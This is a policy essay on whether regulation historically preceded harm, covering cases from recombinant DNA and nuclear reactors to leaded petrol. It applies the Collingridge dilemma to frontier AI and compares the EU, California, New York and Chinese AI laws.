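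It's debatable whether the NIH guidelines counted as a binding rule. They bound anyone who wanted to keep an NIH grant, which covered most of the field, but not private companies, as The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) pointed out. Congress debated several bills and passed none, but at least one city did pass a law. In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everybody through its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*. A review board had first heard 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and the council's vote was unanimous. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to state that no federal, state or local proposal became law.

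The interim rules came three years and eight months after Pollack's call. British officials took almost 27 years to get from their first lifeboat warning to an adequate rule. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) gave two main reasons for the success. The public believed the people who raised the alarm because they were the ones who stood to lose from a pause, and they settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He also admitted that the scientists did not want other people to write their rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial hopes in the earliest gene-cloning work, but nobody had a product to protect yet.

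Asilomar is a flawed model because the danger seems not to have existed. By 1995, Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most such work no longer needed special permission. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk group, found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). She also thought the conference had plausibly *averted* regulation. If so, Asilomar is an example of both an early rule and a future industry heading off a stricter one. The mistake did fairly little harm, because NIH had written the guidelines so that it could loosen them as evidence came in, and it began to do so in earnest at the end of 1978.

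### Nuclear reactors

The United States required licences for commercial nuclear reactors before any existed. A 1946 law had given the government a virtual monopoly of the technology, mostly for military reasons. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage them and to write regulations protecting the public from radiation, according to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, from the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This was approval regulation, because a company needed a licence to build or run a reactor.

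Congress could do this because the government already held the technology and could set terms for handing it over, without taking anything away from a company already selling electricity from reactors. The danger of radiation was also already clear. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of injuries to 1896, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had removed any remaining doubt. The rule therefore came before commercial reactors could cause harm, but decades after radiation was first known to injure people.

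American licensing of nuclear reactors was also weaker than it looked, because the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the industry and police it. The offshore drilling regulator later had the same conflict of interest. In 1956 the commission let a group of companies start building an experimental type of reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had warned that they didn't have enough information to be sure the site was safe. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was hurt. Congress split up the commission in 1974. Licensing did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident five years later. The first disaster at a power reactor happened in 1986 at Chernobyl, which was outside the American system.

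### Embryos and lasers

When the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978, no British statute set out what researchers could do with human embryos in the laboratory. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a criminal ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At around day 15 a faint line called the primitive streak appears, the first trace of a body, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock defended the 14-day limit partly on the ground that days are easy to count.

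Parliament nearly banned embryo research entirely. In February 1985 members voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have done so, and it failed only because its opponents used up the available time. The vote alarmed scientists. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, and researchers began explaining to politicians how their work could help with infertility and inherited disease. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research under licence, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

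When the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act limited embryo research to 14 days in 1990, nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for anything like that long. Two research teams reached about 13 days in 2016, 26 years later. However, the harm was moral. Someone who thinks a 20-day embryo has no interests would say that the Act prevented nothing, which makes it a less useful precedent for a law against mass deaths.

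Blinding lasers are closer to an ordinary physical danger. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s it was clear that lasers could also be built to destroy soldiers' eyesight. Sweden and Switzerland raised this at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and weapons experts, and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. The United States resisted until 1995, when the Pentagon changed its policy. That October, governments adopted a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had begun offering one for sale, but no army was confirmed to have used one in battle.

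Governments gave up little by agreeing to the protocol on blinding laser weapons. It doesn't ban range-finders or targeting lasers, even if they blind someone by accident, and few generals seem to have thought a blinding weapon would win a war. The protocol also has no inspectors. We therefore can't say how many soldiers would have been blinded without it.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear signal for action to that year. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol,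 which aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 only partly fits this category, because the ozone layer was already damaged when diplomats signed it. But scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic hole, and most of the harm to people had not yet happened. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The estimate depends on a calculation of what would have happened without that action, though the chemistry behind it is solid.

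The ozone hole therefore counts as a warning incident, and the treaty as a rule that came before the large-scale harm. DuPont, the largest producer, helped the treaty by dropping its opposition in 1986. By then it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

### A wider search

Five chosen examples disprove "always", but they can't show how common early action is. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) tried a wider search. One researcher looked into 20 leads for about half an hour each and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria:

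- how many years ahead people acted
- how severe the threat was
- how novel it was
- whether the wider scientific community backed the effort
- how complicated a prediction it needed
- how specific the remedy was to that threat
- how little feedback people got along the way

The researcher then took a weighted average. The number of years had a weight of 20 out of 44 and feedback had a weight of 10, so together they accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight.

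The average score was 5.6. Efforts against antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in his 1945 Nobel lecture, scored highest at 7.11. For comparison, the researcher also gave 7.24 to the physicist Leo Szilard and 5.7 to Asilomar. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes how Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936.

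I would not, as a reader, put much weight on the ranking.

AI Impacts disclosed that one person gave every rating after very little reading, and that the leads came from web searches, friends and a bounty. It published a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high one averaged 80% above the low one. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's score, so a few more days of reading might have put several of them ahead of him.

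The scores also don't measure whether a rule came before harm. AI Impacts was looking for people who acted a decade or more ahead against a new kind of threat, with little support from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. Szilard made no rule, and a law passed one year before the first accident, with most experts in favour, would score badly even though it came before any harm.

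The survey's cases averaged only 3.8 on the criterion for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. People preparing for a threat that seemed to offer no practice runs could usually still learn from something similar, as New Orleans could from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts left open whether AI will offer the same chances to learn.

### Alarms that turned out to be false

Lawmakers would have a good reason to wait for harm if early rules usually turned out to be mistakes. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later presented the results for the European Environment Agency. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had acted on a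 suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there. Only four cases qualified. Their full list breaks down like this:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 |
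| False alarm | 4 |

The four were a 1976 US vaccination programme against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease came back. The swine flu programme had the most serious consequences. President Ford said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," and the government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated.

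The four false alarms among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases do not imply a 5% error rate for early rules, because most of the cases came from a few books attacking over-regulation, not from a fair sample of precautionary rules. More than a third of the cases also have no clear answer yet. Where Hansen and Tickner reached a clear verdict on the risk itself, they judged 28 risks real and four not, or one false alarm in eight.

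The verdicts are also open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that many uncertain risks had been labelled "real" without any demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argued that such criteria could miss false alarms even if there were many.

Surprisingly, the list of 88 omits the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which seem to fit the definition of a false alarm quite well because they restricted research over a danger that scientists now think was not real. Hansen and Tickner still concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their evidence can't support that comparison, because the agency's first volume of case studies contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. The study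 does show that critics were often too quick to declare a danger imaginary. Their lists of false alarms included acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer.

### Disasters that never happened

Histories that start from disasters miss the early rules that worked, so they overstate how often rules come after harm. Suppose there are 100 technologies, each of which will cause a disaster if nobody regulates it. Lawmakers regulate 30 of them in time, and the rules work in 27 cases. The other 70 technologies cause disasters and get their rules afterwards. A historian who starts from disasters will find 73 technologies, and in 70 of those cases, or 96%, the rule came too late. Across all 100 technologies, the figure is 70%. These numbers are invented, but the same overstatement occurs whenever early rules prevent some disasters, and it grows as those rules become more effective.

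An early rule that was followed by no harm did not necessarily prevent any. The NIH guidelines, for example, did not stop an epidemic, because none was coming. In most cases, researchers can neither observe nor calculate what would have happened without the rule. Thalidomide and the ozone layer are exceptions. Births in other countries showed what the American refusal to approve thalidomide had prevented, and scientists could calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without regulation.

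The selection problem affects estimates of how often rules come late, but it does not excuse the delays that did happen. Officials had a lifeboat proposal in 1886, for example, and Congress had a boiler bill in 1836.

### What the early cases have in common, and where AI differs

In all five cases the warning came from people whom governments found hard to dismiss, such as the scientists doing the work or the Red Cross. Frontier AI meets this condition. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But unlike Berg and his colleagues, who stopped their experiments while they worked out the rules, the AI companies kept building, which gives sceptics more room to treat their warnings as advertising.

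The early rules also mostly let useful work continue. Gene splicing resumed, embryo research continued up to day 14, and armies kept their range-finders. The AI laws in California and New York also let companies keep developing models. In two of the earlier cases, the people a rule would bind accepted it partly because they feared something worse: outside control of laboratories in 1975 and Powell's ban in 1985.

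AI only partly meets two other conditions. First, most of the early rules used a criterion that an outsider could check, such as a number of days or a list of chemicals. A threshold of computing power is just as easy to check, but it is only a proxy for danger, whereas the rules on CFCs covered the dangerous substance itself. Second, governments had a convenient point of control. NIH paid for the research, the Atomic Energy Commission held the technology, and a small number of companies made most CFCs. It helps that few companies can train a frontier model, but they do so with private money, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single company controls the model.

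Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition that little money be at stake. There was almost no biotechnology industry in 1975 and no commercial reactor in 1954, and hardly anyone made money from blinding lasers. AI companies already have enormous investments and vast numbers of customers. Of the cases in this section, only the CFC rules threatened a large industry, and the biggest producer came to support them once it expected to have a substitute to sell. A company whose main product is a frontier model has no obvious substitute to switch to.

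## What the Collingridge dilemma predicts for frontier AI

In most of the early cases, lawmakers acted before anyone had much money at stake. David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* gives a general reason why this timing matters. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge worried that societies rarely have the knowledge and the ability at the same time.

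While a technology is young, designers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. This is usually called the information problem. The power problem comes years later, when the harms are obvious but so many people and businesses depend on the technology that "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could have redesigned it in almost any way, but they could not have foreseen what it would do to city air. By 1980, when the effects were obvious, hardly anyone could do much about them.

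Entrenchment links the two problems. It happens when investment, habits and interests grow around a technology and make it hard to change. Other technologies also adapt to it, so changing it means changing them too.

### How lead got into petrol and stayed there

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, in which part of the fuel explodes too early and can damage the engine. A penny's worth treated a gallon (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

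At that point a government could have stopped leaded petrol by banning a product that almost no driver had used. It also had some reason to, since the US Public Health Service asked in 1922 whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

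In October 1924, lead vapour at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey drove workers violently insane, and five of them died within about a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted at a government conference in May 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". A panel of six medical experts then investigated for about seven months and reported in January 1926 that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban. The panel admitted that it had studied few people for a short time and urged the government to keep investigating in case wider use made the fuel more dangerous.

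The government stopped investigating, and for about forty years nearly all the research came from the lead industry, especially from Robert Kehoe, a professor who was also medical director of the company selling the additive. He taught that lead was harmless below a certain level in the blood and that the public's levels were far below it.

Meanwhile engines and refineries were changing to suit the additive, as McEvoy (1979) explains in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before burning it, but this causes knock unless the petrol has a high octane number, which measures its resistance to knocking. Lead was the cheapest way to raise that number, so carmakers built engines that needed it. By the late 1970s most European cars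 required 99-octane petrol, but refineries normally reached only 93 to 95 without lead and added it to make up the difference. Lead also protected the valve seats, the rims that an engine's valves close against, which wore away quickly without it. Carmakers could fit tougher seats to new cars, but that would not help the cars already on the road.

Taking lead out of gasoline in 1923 would have meant leaving out one ingredient, but in 1979 it meant more crude oil, different refining, redesigned engines and some arrangement for existing cars. Companies were defending their profits, but drivers also stood to lose, since by McEvoy's estimate each extra octane point let a car go about 1% further on the same fuel.

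The United States removed lead from petrol partly by luck. The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered deep cuts in three other exhaust pollutants, and carmakers planned to meet it with catalytic converters, but leaded petrol ruins them. General Motors had sold its share of the lead business in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency told refiners to reduce lead in stages. The additive's maker sued and won in 1974, then lost in 1976, when the full appeals court held that the agency did not have to prove actual harm first. Sales of leaded petrol for American road vehicles ended in 1996. By then young children's average blood lead had fallen from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6. Needleman and Gee put the delay between Henderson's warning and the phase-outs in America and Europe at 50 to 70 years.

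Leaded petrol fits the power problem much better than the information problem. Nobody in 1908 could have foreseen it, but by 1925 Henderson had described almost exactly what would happen. Experts did lack evidence about small doses. Even in 1979, McEvoy thought the evidence that everyday exposure harmed children's behaviour and intelligence was inconclusive. But this ignorance lasted so long partly because the industry paid for most of the research. Genus and Stirling call the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem", and Collingridge counted it among the obstacles to finding mistakes. The information and power problems can therefore worsen each other, since an industry that has grown rich can afford to keep its critics short of evidence.

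### Collingridge's answer

Genus and Stirling complain that few writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people cannot prove a decision right in advance and can only look for ways in which it is wrong. He thought people dealing with a new technology usually can't list all its possible outcomes, though decision theorists often assume that someone can do this and give each outcome a probability.

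Collingridge therefore advised making corrigible decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply. In practice this meant keeping several versions of a technology in use, so that abandoning one is bearable, and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones. If nobody knows what fixing a mistake would cost, the option with low fixed costs is safer because there is less to write off. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

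By this standard, the 1926 decision on leaded petrol was fairly close to a good one. The panel said it might be wrong and asked for the monitoring that would have revealed the error. One member also wanted chemists to keep looking for less poisonous additives, and petrol blended with alcohol was already in use in many countries. If independent scientists had measured lead in city air in the 1930s, governments might have changed course while most engines could still run without leaded petrol. A decision is corrigible only if somebody monitors its effects and keeps an alternative available, so a promise to review it isn't enough.

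The same idea applies to rules. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were corrigible in this sense.

### When to act, in invented numbers

A small calculation shows why the cost of a mistake matters so much to the timing. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a government will regulate a technology once and has to choose when. The cost it should expect on average is

expected cost = (1 − *p*)*M* + *k* + *H*.

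Here *p* is the chance that the rule has the right target, *M* is the loss from a mistaken rule, *k* is the burden of imposing any rule at all, and *H* is the harm done before the rule is imposed. Over time, *p* rises as lawmakers learn more, but *k* also rises as the technology becomes entrenched, and *H* grows.

| When the rule arrives | *p* | *k* | *H* | Cost if *M* = 100 | Cost if *M* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
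| Early | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 31 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 30 | 5 | 75 | 47 |
| Late | 0.9 | 90 | 60 | 160 | 153 |

If the loss from a mistaken rule, *M*, is 100, an early rule has a 70% chance of causing it, so the expected loss is 70, plus 10 for imposing the rule. That total of 80 compares with 75 in the middle period, so it is better to wait a while. If *M* is only 30, acting early is much better, at 31 against 47. Waiting until the middle period becomes the better choice when *M* rises above about 83. Waiting until late is a bad choice in both columns.

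Collingridge would probably have objected to the formula, because nobody knows *p* early on. But the formula also supports his advice, because the forecast matters less when a rule is easy to correct. With *M* at 30, even an early rule that was certain to miss its target would cost 40, less than the 47 expected from waiting. With *M* at 100, an early rule could cost anywhere from 10 to 110, depending on *p*.

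The example also shows that a small chance of catastrophe doesn't by itself determine when to regulate. Suppose that, without an effective rule, there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing 1,000 before the middle date. This adds 10 to the cost of waiting, bringing it to 85 when *M* is 100. But an early rule aimed at the wrong target wouldn't prevent the disaster either. Since early rules miss 70% of the time, the cost of acting early rises by 7, to 87, so waiting still costs slightly less. With the lower value of *M*, acting early costs 38 and waiting costs 57.

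### Objections to the dilemma

Adam Thierer, a policy writer who favours light regulation, thinks the dilemma is a disguised argument for precaution, by which he means stopping developers from releasing something new until they can show that it is harmless. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he describes the dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the idea that technology changes faster than law, with early control added as the answer. He is right about some of the people who use the argument. He quotes the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who called early management "certainly better" than regulating a technology after it is entrenched. Wallach's position addresses the power problem but not the information problem.

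Thierer's criticism is unfair to Collingridge. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, nobody can know whether an early ban targets the right thing, and a sweeping ban may also be hard to reverse. Thierer ends by predicting that societies will adapt and "muddle through". Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who made that phrase famous, was one of the main influences on Collingridge, according to Genus and Stirling. The two therefore agree more than Thierer suggests, but they differ on whether muddling through works for any technology, as Thierer seems to think, or only for those that people have kept easy to change.

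Opponents reply that Thierer's own position is biased. He is a well-known defender of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission first. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats this view as one of the barriers to giving the public a say over technology.

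Croy's objection is harder to answer. Making a decision correctable costs money, and developers have limited budgets, so they need to know how much to spend on detecting and fixing errors. That depends on how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. In 1908, for example, no one could have worked out the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution. Croy adds that speed sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

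Collingridge's defence was that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining it, without predicting what will happen to it. This seems right for ranking options, since anyone can tell that a power station that takes ten years to build is harder to abandon than a wind turbine. But they can't work out from this how much more to pay for the turbine, so Croy's point still holds for pricing. In the invented example, cutting *M* from 100 to 30 lowers the best available cost from 75 to 31, which makes the cut worth up to 44, though a real government would not have those figures.

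Croy's own solution treats knowledge as a matter of degree, rather than a choice between knowing nothing early and knowing everything too late. When the electric car was new in 1990, people could forecast its effects far better than they could have forecast the petrol car's in 1908. He suggests developing a mix of options, including some that can be corrected later, while little is known, and narrowing the choice as predictions improve.

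Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to Collingridge but find gaps in his work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he didn't explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against a powerful industry. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems, such as climate change, that seem to need large and urgent action. They note that many small steps can add up to a big one, but accept that the tension remains. The same tension exists for AI if a single early mistake could be disastrous, because trial and error depends on people surviving their mistakes.

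### Where the dilemma is mild and where it is severe

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson asks how well the dilemma fits the roughly forty years of experience since Collingridge formed his views. He concludes that the dilemma is real but varies a great deal, and describes three types of risk that governments have handled fairly well and three that they have found harder.

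| Type of risk | Dilemma | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Mild | Good | Ordinary regulation, often late | Known air pollutants |
| Rare disasters in systems with safeguards built in | Mild | Limited | Strong, with few sites and skilled operators | Nuclear power, airliners |
| Extreme risks from research itself | Mild, perhaps | Very poor | Strong, through funding and small research communities | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
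| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Severe | Poor at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, ozone loss |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Severe | Poor | Weak, because many users make the choices | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
| Diffuse, loosely defined capabilities | Severe | Poor | Weak, because rules can easily miss the target | AI, synthetic biology |

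The main lesson is that a new technology can have familiar dangers. A new kind of factory may still give off sulphur dioxide, whose effects chemists already understand. But a familiar hazard can still have unknown effects, as leaded petrol shows. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but the effect of small doses on children's brains was a new discovery. Parson counts that sort of surprise among the difficult cases.

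Parson is cautious about the successes because several decades without a catastrophe don't prove that a system is safe if catastrophes are very rare. He allows that the experts on recombinant DNA and the colliders may have assessed the risk properly or may have been lucky.

Parson puts AI in the last row because the word covers so many activities that people argue over its definition, and lawmakers may draw a boundary that developers can work around, as researchers did with early attempts to ban cloning. But his latest sources date from 2016, and a law about frontier models has a narrower target than "AI". Only a few companies train these models, with expert staff and at a limited number of sites, which makes the field more like nuclear power or aviation. Frontier models lack the safety record of those industries, though, and the broad agreement that strict control is necessary. When a developer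 publishes a model's weights, the technology also moves back towards the last row, because thousands of people can then adapt it in private.

Parson recommends regulating before the knowledge is complete, even at the risk of controlling too much, with rules that officials can later tighten, loosen or redirect. He would let expert bodies decide more of the details, including which products a rule covers, and accepts that this would take some power from elected legislatures. Thierer's charge of precaution fits Parson better than it fits Collingridge, although both want rules that can change.

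### Frontier models

Frontier AI has a new early stage every few months, rather than the single one assumed in the Collingridge dilemma. Before release, only one company has the new model and no customers use it, so withholding or changing it is about as easy as it will ever be. After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict it or take it offline. Individual models also go out of date quickly, so few become entrenched as leaded petrol did.

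The industry does not start afresh with each model. Data centres show all four of Collingridge's warning signs: they are large, they are expensive, they take a long time to build, and they need specialised chips and power supplies. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners forecast high demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra supply, which seemed to confirm the forecast. AI companies may be in a similar circle if they build computing capacity for expected demand and then look for uses to fill it. Each new use adds people who would object to a restriction.

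Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision that is not corrigible. The developer may discover a dangerous ability a week later, which would satisfy the first half of Collingridge's definition, but it can't undo the release. Publication also has advantages by his standards, because it lets independent researchers study the model, which makes mistakes easier to find, and stops users from depending on one supplier. Delaying publication until outsiders have tested the model would keep much of the benefit and leave time to change course.

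Testing is the best reason to think the dilemma may be milder for AI than it was for leaded petrol. Evaluators can check before release whether a model helps with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. General Motors had no comparable data in 1923. If such tests work, people can learn about a danger while the technology is still easy to control, a combination Collingridge thought was rare. But evaluators find only what they look for, and laboratory tests reveal little about harms that depend on how millions of people use a model. If the developer runs all the tests itself, it also risks repeating the Kehoe problem.

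In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen argues that AI sharpens the original dilemma because it changes quickly, is hard to inspect and spreads across many industries, and that governments make the dilemma worse by using AI rules to compete with other states. In the invented example, this rivalry raises *M*, because a country could lose its lead by adopting a mistaken rule. It also slows the growth of *p*, because governments that distrust one another learn less from each other's experience. Shen describes tendencies and doesn't measure how large either effect is.

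### Four predictions

A strict reading of the dilemma predicts no early AI laws, because nobody yet knows enough to justify them. The laws in Europe, California and New York count against that reading. A weaker reading allows for early laws and predicts something about what they will look like. Collingridge did not write about frontier models, but his argument suggests four such predictions.

**Early rules will demand disclosure more than restraint.** Lawmakers who are unsure what the danger is will prefer a rule that does little damage if they are wrong. If the feared harm turns out to be imaginary, making a company publish its safety framework will have been a minor burden, but blocking a useful model will have deprived people of its benefits. Companies also resist disclosure less. This may be a sensible way to begin, because lawmakers could learn from the reports where a stricter rule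 is necessary. However, disclosure only makes a decision correctable if somebody reads the reports and has the power to act on them. An early law that required a regulator's approval before every release would count against this prediction.

**The rules will fit an older form of the technology.** Lawmakers write rules for existing products, which then change, as ocean liners did after the lifeboat table of 1894. A threshold based on training compute will start to miss dangerous models if developers can get the same abilities from smaller training runs, or by letting a model work longer on each task. Lawmakers can address this by letting an agency revise the threshold without a new statute. The prediction is wrong if a law's original definitions still cover the most dangerous models several years later.

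**Lawmakers will weaken the rules as investment grows.** A growing industry has more to lose from a rule and more money to spend on opposing it, and its customers and investors start to share its interests. The obvious time to press for weaker rules is between a law's passage and its enforcement. This prediction is the hardest of the four to test, because officials may also loosen a rule after learning that the danger is small, as NIH did and as Collingridge's method intends. The test is whether the evidence about the danger has changed or only the size of the industry. Ordinary lobbying would weaken rules even without an information problem, so even a clear weakening would be only modest support for the dilemma.

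**Strict limits will wait for an incident.** A ban on releasing certain models would be hard to justify early, when the harm is uncertain, and hard to pass later, when the industry is strong. An incident can help with both, but it may not be enough. In 1924, the deaths of workers making the concentrated lead additive led to bans on leaded petrol almost at once, but the companies argued that the diluted petrol was safe for drivers, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. An AI company could similarly argue that an accident in a test, or with an unusual system, is weak evidence that its ordinary products are dangerous.

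If lawmakers adopted strict limits because of test results alone, before anyone was hurt, that would contradict this last prediction. It would also be the best evidence against applying the dilemma to AI at all, because lawmakers would have learned of a danger and acted on it while acting was still easy.

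## What the AI laws require before harm occurs

One prediction drawn from Collingridge was that early rules would require disclosure more than restraint. The frontier AI laws of California and New York fit this prediction closely. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, and in China companies must clear public chatbots with the authorities before release.

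The table gives each law's main terms. An "operation" is a single piece of arithmetic that a computer performs while training a model.

| | EU: AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | China: Interim Measures on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
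| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model by release day | Same as California, plus a filed statement of owners and contacts | Security assessment and filing, for services that could sway public opinion |
| Reports afterwards | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Unlawful content, once the company finds it |
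| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |
| Regulator's agreement before release | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in practice for most public chatbots |

### Drawing the line by computing power

The EU Act applies its heaviest model duties only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that it says include the number of users and access to tools. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office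 within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong in the class. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so officials should usually hear about a model while it is still in training.

The American threshold is ten times higher. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. The duties concerning catastrophic risk apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same definitions.

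These thresholds could go out of date as the lifeboat table of 1894 did. A developer that built a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations would owe neither state a report on it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute. That makes the European threshold more corrigible, in Collingridge's sense, provided the Commission uses the power.

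### Duties before release

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The details are in a separate document, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not must convince the European Commission some other way. The Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and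 Meta is not on the list.

A signatory works through a fixed sequence before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could happen.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. It compares the results with limits it has set in advance. These are usually measurable levels of capability, and at least one level must lie above what the model can do.
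4. It adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, and for safeguards that people may get around.
5. If the risk is still unacceptable, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards, and starts again.

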